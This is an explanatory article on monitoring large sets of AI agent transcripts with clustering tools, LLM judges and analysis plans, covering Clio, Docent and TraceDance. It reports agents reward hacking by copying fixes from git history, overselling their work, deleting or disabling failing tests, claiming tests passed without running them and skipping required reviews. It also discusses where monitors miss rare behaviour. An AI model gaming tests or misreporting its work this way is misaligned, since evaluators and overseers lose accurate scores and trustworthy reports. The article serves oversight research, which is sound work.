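# Finding unexpected behaviours in large sets of AI agent logs

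## What agent logs contain and why machines are used to read them

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to work on a task. The model writes a request, such as to run a command or open a file. The software around it carries out the request and returns the result, which the model reads before writing its next request. This loop continues until the agent submits its work or uses up its budget. Programmers use agents for ordinary software work, and researchers test them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring.

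A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. Every run leaves a transcript, or agent log, which contains the task instruction, the agent's messages, its tool calls and their outputs, and the model's reasoning where the model and set-up make it visible. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) also counts timestamps, error codes and the scores from the original test as part of the log. An action is a single step in a run, usually one tool call with its result.

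Here is an invented run of five actions. The agent must repair a function that converts text such as "1h30m" to seconds, and twelve tests determine whether the repair passes. The project uses git, a program that stores successive versions of every file.

| Action | Visible reasoning | Tool call | Tool output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the tests to see what breaks. | `pytest test_duration.py` | 3 failed, 9 passed |
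| 2 | Look at the function. | `cat duration.py` | 41 lines of code |
| 3 | Check how this file has changed. | `git log --all --oneline duration.py` | 4 versions, the newest labelled "handle mixed units" |
| 4 | The newest version should work. | `git show 4e1c9a:duration.py > duration.py` | no output |
| 5 | Run the tests again. | `pytest test_duration.py` | 12 passed |

The agent then submits its work with the message "I fixed the parser so that it handles mixed units", and the benchmark records a success. But in action 4 the agent had copied the maintainers' fix from the project's history, which the task's designers had forgotten to remove. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring or the environment without doing the intended task.

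### What the score leaves out

In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) found real agents doing the same thing on Commit0, a benchmark that removes the code from a software project and has the agent write it again. The original scores did not distinguish code the agent had written from code it had copied. After the maintainers blocked access to the old history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost between 12 and 13 points each.

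A score can also make an agent look worse than it is. *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) investigates why GPT-5.1 Codex scored 11.4 percentage points lower than its predecessor, GPT-5 Codex, on a benchmark of command-line tasks. It was published by Transluce, a research lab that makes Docent, a tool for asking questions about transcripts. The transcripts showed that the newer model ran out of time in 49% of its runs, against 29% for the older one, and that the instructions never mentioned a time limit. On the tasks where neither model ran out of time, the newer one led by 7 points, so the overall gap reflected the undisclosed time limit as well as skill. This comparison doesn't settle which model is better, because it leaves out the slow tasks, which may differ in other ways too.

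*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gives the general reason for reading transcripts. Pass rates do not measure how readily a model takes disruptive actions or misreports its progress, so two models with the same pass rate may differ in both.

### Why people cannot read it all

Transluce points out that a single transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, the words or pieces of words that language models read and write. UK AI Security Institute staff examined 6,390 transcripts from one set of cybersecurity tasks. Most were 100 to 800 messages long, and many exceeded 10,000 words. If they averaged 10,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 4,260 hours to read them all. That is more than two working years, by which time the models would be out of date.

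Newer tests are longer. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) analysed one run in which an agent had to produce a machine-learning paper. The main agent made 554 tool calls and started 79 sub-agents. The run generated 13 million tokens, 89% of them in the sub-agents' work. At three words to four tokens (a rough rule, especially for code), that would take about 650 hours to read. The reader also needs to know the subject and connect events thousands of messages apart.

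So evaluators use language models for much of the first reading. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes using such tools to find and fix cases of cheating in the centre's own tests. People still read a selection of the logs, but the tool strongly influences what is in it.

### Checking for a known behaviour, or finding a new one

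An analyst may search a set of transcripts for a known behaviour, such as refusing the task or falsely claiming success, and count the cases. Or the analyst may want to find behaviours that nobody has thought to ask about. Zhong and colleagues call the first task supervised monitoring and the second unsupervised monitoring. Plainer names are checking and discovering.

The distinction matters even with a capable model, because a model asked to flag anything bad can miss an exploit that nobody has described to it. In a test close to this, Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an action in which an agent on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults, ran `git log` to get at the official repair. The model rated the action as not suspicious and called it "a routine investigation step". It recognised the problem when they added the report that explained the exploit. One action and one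 model can't establish a failure rate, and the researchers don't claim that models will always miss such exploits. But the mistake is easy to understand, because programmers look at version history every day. Action 3 in the invented run would worry nobody who didn't know that the history contained the answer.

Discovery questions, unlike checks, do not name a particular behaviour to look for. *Insights Generator* (2026) presents a system for diagnosing agents from large sets of transcripts, and tests it and its rivals with a question that asks for "recurring errors, silent failures, systematic efficiency issues, unexpected strengths" and differences between groups of runs. The question still lists kinds of behaviour, and a model given that list will tend to report something for each kind, so openness is a matter of degree.

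In practice, each of the two jobs helps with the other. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, first read individual coding agent sessions and picked out two behaviours that looked worrying, then built automatic checks to measure them across 8,600 sessions.

### From transcripts to clusters

Many discovery tools follow some version of one sequence: sample, summarise, embed, cluster, label, read.

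The choice of which logs to sample limits which behaviours an analysis can find. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) draws on 345,667 transcripts from 21 public benchmarks and excludes runs with fewer than five events and runs in which several agents worked together. These filters suit a study of how individual models behave, but they rule out finding behaviour that occurs only between agents. For analysts looking for cheating, Dubois and colleagues suggest selecting successful runs that took suspiciously few steps.

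A language model then writes a short summary of each transcript or each action. Raw text is unsuitable, according to Zhong and colleagues, because it makes items group by project. Two agents looking for a function in different programs end up far apart merely because the programs use different words. The summary should include only what the agent was trying to do, and later steps cannot recover anything it omits. For action 4 above, "replaces a file with a later version from the project history" preserves evidence that "updates the parser" would omit. *TraceDance* (2026), which covers 20,000 sessions of two agent products, reduces each session to one phrase for its subject area and one for the type of task. These phrases are enough to learn what people use agents for, but not to detect a copied file.

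Next, an embedding model turns each summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions* (2025) uses embeddings of 1,536 numbers. A common measure of closeness between two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them, $u \cdot v / (\lVert u \rVert \lVert v \rVert)$, which is near 1 for close paraphrases and lower for texts with less in common.

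A cluster is a group of items that an algorithm places together because their embeddings or descriptions are similar. The algorithm in both of these studies is k-means, which needs the number of clusters, $k$, in advance. It places $k$ centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the assignments settle. The aim is a small value of

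$$\sum_i \lVert v_i - \mu_{c(i)} \rVert^2,$$

where $v_i$ is the embedding of item $i$ and $\mu_{c(i)}$ is the centre of its cluster. Every item lands in some cluster, however strange the item is. *TraceDance* has 20 clusters for its 20,000 sessions, an average of 1,000 each, so a dozen bizarre sessions could disappear into a large ordinary group (failures too rare to form a cluster are a standing problem for this whole family of methods). Nor does anything in the data dictate the right $k$. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions* gets round this by starting from k-means and then asking a language model which clusters to merge, on the evidence of ten summaries from each of the two candidates and ten from elsewhere.

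A model also writes the labels, usually from a handful of items per cluster, or from all of them if they fit. A label describes what most of the items share, so someone who reads only labels will miss behaviours that appear in a minority of items. As a last step, a person therefore needs to read the raw transcripts behind a cluster and check whether the label, which is only a hypothesis until then, is true of them.

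### Three ways to search

Analysts can cluster logs without a query. Once they have something to look for, they can use three common methods, which differ in cost and in what they miss.

Keyword search takes the least effort. A search for `git show` would quickly find action 4, along with every innocent use of the same command. Keyword search does badly when the behaviour has no fixed wording. Dubois and colleagues searched for refusals with the terms "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" and found a few, then read other transcripts and found clear refusals in different words.

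Embedding search converts the query into an embedding and returns the items whose embeddings are nearest to it. A search for "the agent declines to continue" can therefore find a refusal that shares no words with the query. The search ranks results but doesn't classify them as matches or non-matches, so the analyst has to decide how far down the list to read. A transcript that discusses refusals may also rank above one that contains a refusal.

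The third way is an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether a transcript shows a stated behaviour by applying a written decision rule, called a rubric. Zhang's rubrics each contain a definition, a procedure for deciding, worked examples and an answer format. One covers overselling, where an agent makes its work sound more complete than it is. In one session that the judge flagged, the agent said it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one that it couldn't convert. A keyword search can't detect this, because it requires comparing the closing claim with something the agent did earlier. The judge has to read the whole session, so it costs far more to run than the other two methods. AISI and others call any automatic check of this sort a scanner, from a keyword pattern to an LLM judge.

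### Recall, precision and prevalence

Suppose a scanner checks 1,000 runs for reward hacking, and someone has also read all 1,000 and knows which ones contain it. The counts below are invented.

| | Reward hacking | No reward hacking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner flags the run | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Scanner does not flag it | 5 | 965 | 970 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of true cases that the method finds, here 15 of 20, or 75%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true, here 15 of 30, or 50%. Prevalence is the share of runs (or of actions) in which the behaviour occurs, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. The scanner flagged 3% of the runs, so anyone who reported its raw output as the prevalence would overstate it by half. Overall accuracy is misleading because the scanner classifies 980 of the 1,000 runs correctly, the same number as a scanner that never flags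 anything.

A prevalence of 2% is realistic. In a public collection of coding sessions, Zhang's judges flagged 1.8% of sessions for severe overselling and 1.9% for severe weakening of oversight, such as skipping a required review. In Transluce's own coding sessions, the figures were 0.1% and 0.0%. The accuracy of these rates depends on the judges' precision and recall.

The 5 in the lower left of the table is the hard number to get. A person can measure precision in an afternoon by reading the 30 flagged runs. Measuring recall also requires reading runs the scanner didn't flag, so Dubois and colleagues advise sampling those as well. Recall is even harder to measure for discovery, because without a list of behaviours there is no total to divide by. Zhong and colleagues don't report precision or recall for their discovery method. They count how many actions a person has to look at before reaching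 the first confirmed problem, which measures saved effort but not how many problems were missed.

### Missed failures and false patterns

One error an analyst can make when relying on these tools is to miss a failure that is in the transcripts. The paper-writing run shows how hard it is to tell whether a behaviour was missed or never occurred. Pilditch and colleagues had a model give each of the main agent's 580 outputs one label for the kind of research work it contained, and only two were labelled as forming a hypothesis. The agent may have rarely formed hypotheses, or it may have formed them in outputs that were mainly about something else, where the limit of one label per output hid them. The researchers accept both explanations as possible and treat a missing label as weak evidence that the behaviour was absent.

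The other error is a false pattern, or artefact, that comes from the tool or the sample rather than the agents. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026) presents a system in which a language model builds the categories at every stage. It warns that the categories can inherit the model's blind spots and need human review before anyone treats them as fact. A model that analyses data by writing its own code may also misread a file or pick examples that support its conclusion, and Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) notes that such mistakes don't show in the finished output.

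Running the tool again tests whether the model is consistent, but a model with a fixed misunderstanding will repeat the same mistake. In the paper-writing run, the model labelled every output five times and gave the same answer all five times for 81.7% of them. Reading the transcripts behind a claimed pattern is a better test, and it works well for catching false patterns, provided the tool has kept links to the transcripts. It helps much less with missed failures, because the analyst has no flagged transcript to open and must search the runs that the tool didn't flag.

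## Grouping conversations by what they are about: Anthropic's Clio

In December 2024 Anthropic, which makes Claude, described Clio, a tool for learning what people use Claude for (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). Clio groups samples of up to about 2.3 million conversations by subject, so analysts can see patterns of use without reading anyone's messages. Other researchers had already used language models to summarise and cluster ordinary text. Tamkin and colleagues applied the idea to private conversations with a major assistant, and published their prompts, their tests and most of their settings. This made Clio a template for later work, including work on agents.

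Most of the conversations in the original study were between a person and a chatbot. Anthropic now calls the tool Anthropic Insights, and in spring 2026 the company let three outside research groups use it for their own studies. One was METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, METR studied the use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

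### From a conversation to a cluster

Clio starts with a random sample of conversations. Analysts who want only part of the traffic can first have Claude 3 Haiku, a small, cheap model, answer a yes-or-no question about each conversation.

The next stage extracts facets, which are attributes of a conversation. Ordinary code can compute some of them, such as the number of turns. For others, Haiku reads the conversation and answers a question, usually "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" The answer can be two sentences at most and must leave out names and other proper nouns. Haiku also rates how concerning the conversation is, from 1 to 5.

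Tamkin and colleagues estimate that running Clio on 100,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each costs $48.81, including $45 for Haiku's reading. At the same prices, 100,000 agent transcripts of 100,000 tokens each would cost about $2,500.

An embedding model then turns each answer into 768 numbers. Clio embeds the answers to one question at a time, so the question determines which conversations end up close together. Two conversations in which people want help with a tax form will be close together if the question is about the request, but may be far apart if it is about how people phrase their prompts. Clio could therefore group conversations by something other than subject, although most of the published results are about subjects and tasks.

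Clio clusters the embeddings with k-means, and $k$ can be many thousands. Tamkin and colleagues chose k-means because conversations blend into one another instead of forming separate groups, and the algorithm divides such data into neighbourhoods surprisingly well. They don't publish their values of $k$, which someone could use to work out how much coordinated activity would probably avoid getting its own cluster.

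To name a cluster, a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reads 50 summaries drawn at random from inside it and 50 from just outside. The model then writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words. It is prompted to choose a name that reflects most of the summaries "rather than reflecting only one or two" and distinguishes the cluster from its neighbours.

Thousands of names are too many to read, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy. It embeds the names and descriptions, uses k-means again to gather them into neighbourhoods of about 40, and has Sonnet propose broader categories for each neighbourhood. Sonnet then removes duplicates, assigns every cluster to the category that fits best, and renames each category according to what it now contains. Clio repeats this until the top level is short enough to browse. With $L$ levels, the target number of clusters shrinks by the same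 factor at each step:

$$\frac{n_l}{n_{l-1}} = \left(\frac{n_{\text{top}}}{n_{\text{base}}}\right)^{1/(L-1)}$$

If a hierarchy has three levels, with 1,000 clusters at the base and 10 categories at the top, each level has one tenth as many groups as the level below it, so the middle level has 100.

Two conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, show how much detail is lost at higher levels of the hierarchy. One user asked how to reduce the load on a graphics processor while training a language model. Another wanted examples of things that are "epistemologically real but not metaphysically real". Their base clusters are sensible and quite different, one for technical guidance on language models and the other for deep philosophical questions. Two levels up, both conversations fall under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields".

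Clio has four layers of privacy protection. First, it instructs the model that writes the summaries to leave out private details. Second, it discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Third, it instructs Sonnet to leave private details out of the cluster descriptions. Fourth, it grades each description for privacy and removes those that fail. In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated grader found identifying information in about 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% of the summaries, and none of the cluster descriptions. But *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a local copy of Clio and found that these layers were not enough to protect users.

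### Recovering known topics

Nobody knows the mix of subjects in real traffic, so Tamkin and colleagues generated conversations whose subjects they knew. They wrote 20 broad categories by hand, such as financial planning and investment, and had a version of Claude trained to be helpful without the usual refusals divide each one into narrower topics. Claude then wrote opening messages on those topics, in randomly varied lengths, tones and languages, and continued each conversation as if with a real user. This produced 19,476 conversations in 15 languages.

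Clio summarised and clustered these conversations without seeing the categories. The researchers then gave it the 20 true categories and had it assign each cluster to the best fit. A conversation counted as correct if Clio assigned its cluster to the conversation's true category. Clio got 94% right, against 5% for random guessing. On a second set of conversations, covering 18 harmful or unethical topics, it got 84% right. The researchers attribute the drop partly to overlap between the categories and partly to Claude's evasiveness about such material, which also lowered the quality of the test conversations.

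The 94% therefore measures how well Clio sorts conversations into categories that someone has supplied. Discovery is harder because the categories have to come from the data. The researchers also ran Clio without the list, but they judged the result by eye and gave no score. Most of the categories Clio produced made sense, but one, called "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues", included a large share of the questions about geopolitics.

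Real conversations are also harder to analyse than the generated ones, which each began from a single topic, because they move between subjects. When Anthropic staff compared 200 real conversations with their summaries, they found 96% of the summaries accurate. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations on several subjects omitted some requests. This matters for agent transcripts, which are often much longer than chats. Claude models also wrote and interpreted the generated conversations, so a kind of conversation that Claude would neither write nor recognise could be missing from both the test data and the results.

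The test also included nothing rare. The categories held 974 conversations on average. Clio got 6% of the conversations wrong, or about 1,170, so it could in principle miss an entire category and still score 94%. That didn't happen here, since the recovered proportions were close to the true ones. But a group of ten strange conversations would be 0.05% of the set, and missing all of them would barely change the score. Measuring how often Clio misses such small groups would require planting rare behaviours in the data, which this test did not do.

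### Coordinated abuse and unknown problems

When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it switches off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check. A small number of authorised staff can trace a suspicious cluster to the accounts behind it and read the conversations.

Clio's clearest successes involve patterns of abuse that span many accounts. In one case, it found a large cluster of requests for search-engine keywords, all on the same topic and from many accounts. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were automated and coordinated, and removed them. Another cluster contained sexually explicit role-play from many accounts that all used the same elaborate prompt structure. A third investigation found accounts that were reselling access to Claude. According to Tamkin and colleagues, several of these attempts used wording that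 would have got past simple text matching. Clustering suits this kind of abuse because the operator needs to send many similar requests, which Clio then groups together.

There is less evidence that Clio finds unknown problems. In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer. It then ran Clio because its staff doubted they had foreseen every risk. Tamkin and colleagues report that the results helped refine safety measures and led to action against some accounts, but they name no new kind of harm. Before the US elections in November 2024, staff filtered for political conversations and reviewed the clusters. Clio helped them find election-related activity to remove, but most of it was ordinary campaign work, such as writing campaign material, which Anthropic's rules already prohibited.

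A third use did turn up surprises about Anthropic's own safeguards. Anthropic runs classifiers, models trained to flag harmful conversations. For a sample of 500,000 conversations, the researchers compared how often the classifiers flagged each cluster with the average concern score that Claude gave it. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71 across clusters, but they disagreed on some clusters. The classifiers often flagged advice on job applications, perhaps because a CV is full of personal details. They also flagged combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons, a tabletop role-playing game, which people would be unlikely to test for in advance. But they often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. The method treated Claude's concern score as the truth, so it would not have revealed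 anything that both Claude and the classifiers misjudged.

### What a minimum size hides

The minimum cluster size protects privacy because a description of many people's conversations is unlikely to identify any one of them. It also removes rare events. The rule depends only on a cluster's size, so it removes one person's attempt to do something terrible along with one person's medical worry.

Tamkin and colleagues do not publish their minimum cluster size. A behaviour with prevalence $p$ occurs about $pN$ times in a sample of $N$ conversations, so if the minimum is 50 conversations, the figure Annamalai and colleagues use as an illustration, the behaviour can form its own cluster only if $p$ is at least $50/N$. That is one conversation in 2,000 for a sample of 100,000, and one in 20,000 for a sample of a million. The behaviour would have to be more common if its cases were split among several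 clusters. Clio also requires a minimum number of accounts, so it would discard a cluster of ten thousand identical strange requests if they all came from one account.

Rare cases may also be missed when they are grouped into a large cluster of ordinary conversations, because the cluster's name won't reflect them. This can happen even when safety staff switch off the minimum cluster size. A larger $k$ would help, since rare cases make up a larger share of smaller clusters, but it would also produce more names to read and, where the minimum applies, leave more clusters below it.

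Tamkin and colleagues list difficulty detecting rare behaviour among the fundamental limitations of Clio's design. They say that Clio is not useful for finding "a single example of extreme misuse" and can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

### Summarising one user at a time

Two months after Clio, Anthropic's safeguards team published a method that doesn't need many similar conversations. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues apply it to Claude's computer use, where each step may look harmless on its own. Someone who has Claude click a button on a website could be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks.

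The method first uses a model to summarise each interaction, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and screenshots, in a few hundred tokens covering what the user wanted and what happened in the real world. The model then takes hundreds of these summaries in one prompt, typically all from one user, and writes a report on the whole group. The report describes the types of use, assesses possible harms, and assigns a harm level that determines which users get human review. It also cites representative interactions so that a reviewer can check its claims.

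This fills a gap in Clio, because one unusual user is enough to produce a report. The model is also given a list of known harms and told to flag anything else that is overtly harmful. It made a small but real discovery this way when it flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the list did not explicitly cover. Anthropic uses both methods, and Clio still has the advantage when an operator spreads the work over many accounts, since each account's report may then look unremarkable.

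Staff compared the first-level summaries with the originals and rated 96% of them accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to judge harm. The user-level reports are harder to evaluate. Reviewers read a report first, and if they agreed that it suggested a violation, they then read the cited interactions and a random sample of others. Sumers and colleagues found the reports highly reliable when checked this way, but the procedure mainly tests precision. If a report left out something harmful and the user looked innocent as a result, the reviewer would have little reason to look further. Apart from activity by known testers, the worst real misuse Sumers and colleagues had seen was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces, but worse misuse could have been missed for the same reason.

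### The same design applied to agents

*TraceDance*, from researchers at ByteDance and the University of Illinois Chicago, follows Clio's approach for its 20,000 sessions. Half come from Claude Code and half from OpenClaw, an agent that people use for messages, scheduling and other everyday work. The paper uses k-means to group the short phrases for subject area and for type of task separately, with $k = 20$ each time.

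It is unclear from the description whether the researchers clustered the two agents' sessions together, for an average of 1,000 per cluster, or separately, for an average of 500. Suppose a cluster has 500 sessions and ten of them (2%) are odd in the same way. If the naming model is given 50 summaries, as in Clio, the sample will include one of the ten on average, and about 35% of the time it will include none. Even two or three of them in the sample would leave the name unchanged, because the other 47 or 48 summaries determine what "most" of the cluster is about.

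K-means is also unlikely to give the ten a cluster of their own. Splitting a cluster into groups of $a$ and $b$ items reduces the sum of squared distances, which the algorithm tries to make small, by

$$\frac{ab}{a+b}\,D^2,$$

where $D$ is the distance between the centres of the two groups. For 10 sessions against 490, the fraction is 9.8. For an ordinary cluster that divides into two halves of 250, it is 125. The ten odd sessions would therefore have to lie about 3.6 times as far from the rest as the two halves lie from each other before a centre of their own saved more.

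Ten agents that disabled a failing test probably wouldn't lie far from honest ones, since "web development" and "fixing a bug" would describe both equally well. The ten might also end up in several different clusters. When a session grew so long that the software had to condense its earlier part, the model that wrote the phrases was given only what came before the first condensation, so nothing the agent did later could affect the grouping.

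The researchers looked for misbehaviour separately, because the clusters were not meant to find it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a cheap model, went through the same number of reserved sessions and extracted possible bad behaviours with the evidence for each. GPT-5.6-Sol, a stronger model, then grouped equivalent findings into families. This is still describing and grouping, but the descriptions now focus on what the agent did wrong, so ten disabled tests would at least be described as disabled tests. People then kept only the families that recurred and that a program could locate from recorded events, so a serious failure that happened once would have been excluded. The 28 families in the main results include claiming that tests passed without running them, and retrying a failed action without changing anything.

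To find more cases of a chosen behaviour, *TraceDance* runs a small program over the other 232,557 sessions. The program looks for signs such as an error followed by an identical command, and the cheap model reads only the sessions that match. In a comparison on three behaviours, with a budget of 10 million tokens, this approach found 57 confirmed sessions on average, compared with 37 for keyword search followed by the same confirmation step and about 17 for having the model read sessions directly. Two human annotators checked 100 of the resulting cases, and in 84 they both agreed that the agent had shown the reported behaviour.

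The researchers use these cases to test other models. They cut each session just before the agent's mistake and have a different model write the next turn. Nine recent models responded acceptably 26.7% of the time on average. The researchers chose moments when an agent had gone wrong, so that figure doesn't measure how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. Similarly, the count of 57 confirmed sessions shows how many cases the search found on a fixed budget, not what share of all cases it found.

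## Asking questions of transcripts: Transluce's Docent

Docent, which Transluce released in March 2025, usually starts from a question, while Clio groups conversations without the analyst having to say what to look for. The analyst loads a collection of transcripts into Docent and types something like "problems with the environment the agent is working in". A language model then reads each transcript and reports whatever fits. The first version also summarised long transcripts, clustered the search results, and let the analyst rerun an agent after changing something. Each cluster held answers to the analyst's question, whereas a Clio cluster holds whole conversations.

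A strong model has to reread every transcript for each new question. That is affordable for the hundreds or thousands of runs in a typical benchmark, but much less so for Clio's millions of conversations.

### From a vague question to a rubric

Docent treats every search query as a rubric. Transluce advises people who don't know exactly what they want to start with something general, such as "cases of cheating", and make it more specific once they have seen some results. Specific rubrics can be hard to write. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk on Transluce's work, points out that even people struggle to agree on what counts as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). According to Transluce, LLM judges add to the difficulty by applying rubrics literally and inconsistently, and they often latch onto a phrase in a way the rubric's author didn't intend.

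Docent offers a refinement agent, a model that helps the analyst write a rubric. The analyst describes the behaviour in a sentence. The agent samples some transcripts, drafts a step-by-step decision procedure, points out ambiguous cases, and asks how to treat them. It revises the draft after each answer. When the analyst is satisfied, Docent applies the rubric to the whole collection and by default marks each run "match" or "no match".

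Suppose an analyst types "cheating" and the collection includes the invented run in which an agent copied the maintainers' fix from the project's history. The first draft might count any look at the history as cheating. The refinement agent could ask whether looking is enough, and whether copying counts if the instructions never forbade it. If the analyst replies that only copying counts, with or without a ban, the rubric might become:

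1. Find any point where the agent obtained code that solves the task and that it did not write.
2. Check whether that code is in the final submission.
3. If both hold, answer "match" and cite the two places. Otherwise answer "no match".

This rubric catches the copied fix without flagging a programmer's ordinary look at old versions. But it misses an agent that passed by deleting a failing test, which most people would also call cheating. Refining a rubric can therefore make it more consistent but narrower, and an analyst who only wanted to know whether anything was wrong may end up with a rubric that detects just one kind of problem well.

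Analysts can also label runs by hand. The refinement agent uses their disagreements with the judge to propose better wording for the rubric. Analysts can use the same labels to measure the judge's accuracy, which even a clear rubric doesn't guarantee.

The judge's explanation of each result includes citations, which Docent displays as links to the relevant parts of the transcript. A reader checking a flagged run can go straight to the cited passage instead of searching through hundreds of messages. The link shows that the passage exists, but the reader still has to decide whether it supports the claim.

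### Missing packages on InterCode

Transluce's best example of using Docent comes from InterCode, a benchmark that includes capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent must solve a security puzzle to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. Docent's analysis of GPT-4o's attempts showed that the agent was calling software packages its test environment didn't have. Transluce added the packages, and the solve rate rose from 68.6% to 78%. Evaluators use tasks like these to judge how much a model could help an attacker, so a faulty environment can make a model look safer than it is.

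Without the second measurement, Transluce would have had only a cluster of transcripts with a label such as "missing packages", which could be accurate without explaining the failures. An agent that gets an error from one program may solve the puzzle with another, or it may fail later because it can't do the cryptography. Adding the packages and running the tasks again directly tests whether the missing packages caused the failures. If the model, the tasks and the other settings stay the same, any difference in the score comes from the packages or from chance.

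In the rerun, the failure rate fell from 31.4% to 22%, a relative drop of about 30%, so most failures had some other cause or would have happened anyway. Counting the transcripts in the cluster couldn't have shown the size of this effect, because the count includes runs where the missing package made no difference.

How far to trust a rise of 9.4 points depends on the number of runs, since an agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. For $n$ independent runs before the change and $n$ after it, the standard error of the difference is

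$$\sqrt{\frac{0.686 \times 0.314 + 0.78 \times 0.22}{n}}.$$

With 100 runs on each side, this is 6.2 points, so a rise of 9.4 points could easily be luck. With 1,000 runs on each side, it is 2.0 points, and luck is a poor explanation for the same rise.

Even a large and reliable rise doesn't show whether the packages repaired a broken test or made the puzzles easier than their designers intended. Inspect Evals' *InterCode*, a public version of the benchmark, also installs extra packages "commonly used to solve the tasks", so its maintainers evidently consider such tools a reasonable part of the set-up.

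The Commit0 result is strong evidence for the same reason, since the scores fell once the maintainers blocked access to the old project history.

### What would confirm the Terminal-Bench explanation

Transluce's account of why GPT-5.1 Codex scored below GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench rests on weaker evidence. Claude Code wrote a script that paired each failed run by one model with a successful run by the other on the same task. For each of the more than 100 pairs, a judge wrote a paragraph explaining the failure, and a second step looked for patterns across the pairs. GPT-5 Codex tended to make engineering mistakes, such as corrupting a file while writing to it. GPT-5.1 Codex tended to run out of time during long processes, such as training a model, installing large packages or cracking a password. Transluce then checked this explanation by counting time-outs, which occurred in 49% of GPT-5.1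 Codex's runs and 29% of GPT-5 Codex's.

The count was a necessary check. Transluce warns in its advice on *Analysis Plans* that a language model asked to compare two transcripts will probably produce a difference even if there isn't a valid one. It recommends using such comparisons to propose hypotheses, not to validate them. For instance, to find out whether one model explores fewer files, the analyst should have the judge measure exploration in each transcript separately and then compare the measurements.

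The time-out count doesn't show whether the newer model would have scored higher with more time, and Transluce says only that time-outs "probably" explain the regression. An agent may time out because it can't solve the task and keeps trying.

Some arithmetic shows how much the explanation has to assume. Suppose every timed-out run counts as a failure, and a share $q$ of each model's timed-out runs would have succeeded without the limit. Removing the limit would then close the 11.4-point gap only if

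$$0.49q - 0.29q \geq 0.114,$$

which requires $q$ to be at least 57%. That is possible, but slow tasks are probably harder than average. If $q$ were 30%, extra time would close 6 points of the gap and leave 5.4 unexplained. The newer model's lead on the tasks without time-outs gives no estimate of $q$.

The obvious experiment is to run both models again on every task, several times each, with a much longer time limit. If the gap disappears, the limit caused it. A second experiment would keep the limit and state it in the instructions. This would test the more interesting part of Transluce's explanation, that GPT-5.1 Codex chose slow methods because it didn't know about the limit. Both models need the same change, since the question is whether it helps one more than the other. It would also help to record the speed of the machines, because the number of time-outs could differ between two sets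 of runs for reasons unrelated to skill, and the gap on the official leaderboard is only 6.5 points (36.9% against 43.4%).

A larger repair of the same benchmark shows why a fault that lowers scores may not explain a gap between models. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re corrected defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Across 19 agents, scores rose by up to 12 points, but the ranking barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958 between the two versions (1 would mean an identical order). The announcement of the corrected version (Terminal-Bench, 2026) reports the largest gains on tasks where outside software had changed, resources didn't match the task, or the task was wrongly specified. Those defects had lowered many agents' scores. Two particular models could still swap places while the overall ranking stays stable, so the Codex question still needs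 its own experiment.

### From search to analysis plans

Transluce's older introduction to the tool, *Welcome to Docent*, told new users to begin with search and clustering. Transluce no longer recommends either that approach or rubric refinement as the main way to work, but both features remain for people with existing searches and rubrics. For new work, it recommends analysis plans, which it introduced in June 2026.

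The analyst puts a question to a coding agent such as Claude Code, and the agent writes a short program made of two kinds of step. A query step selects, groups or counts data using a restricted form of SQL, a standard database language, and involves no language model. A reading step gives the results of a query to a language model, with a prompt. The documentation's example, which looks for common mistakes, has four steps:

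| Step | Kind | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Query | Selects 100 transcripts, one per row of a table |
| 2 | Reading | A small model reads each transcript separately and summarises any mistakes in one or two sentences |
| 3 | Query | Gathers the 100 summaries into a single row |
| 4 | Reading | A stronger model reads all the summaries together and sorts them into 5 to 10 categories |

The number of rows in a query's result determines how many model calls the next reading step makes, so step 2 makes 100 calls and step 4 makes one. This example doesn't use embeddings or k-means. The model in step 4 can group mistakes by cause even if the summaries describe them differently, which clustering embeddings might not do. But the summaries all have to fit in one prompt, and the categories depend on a single answer from one model.

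After the coding agent writes the program, Docent lays out the steps on a web page, where a person can read each query and prompt and approve the reading steps before they run. The page then shows a table of results for every step.

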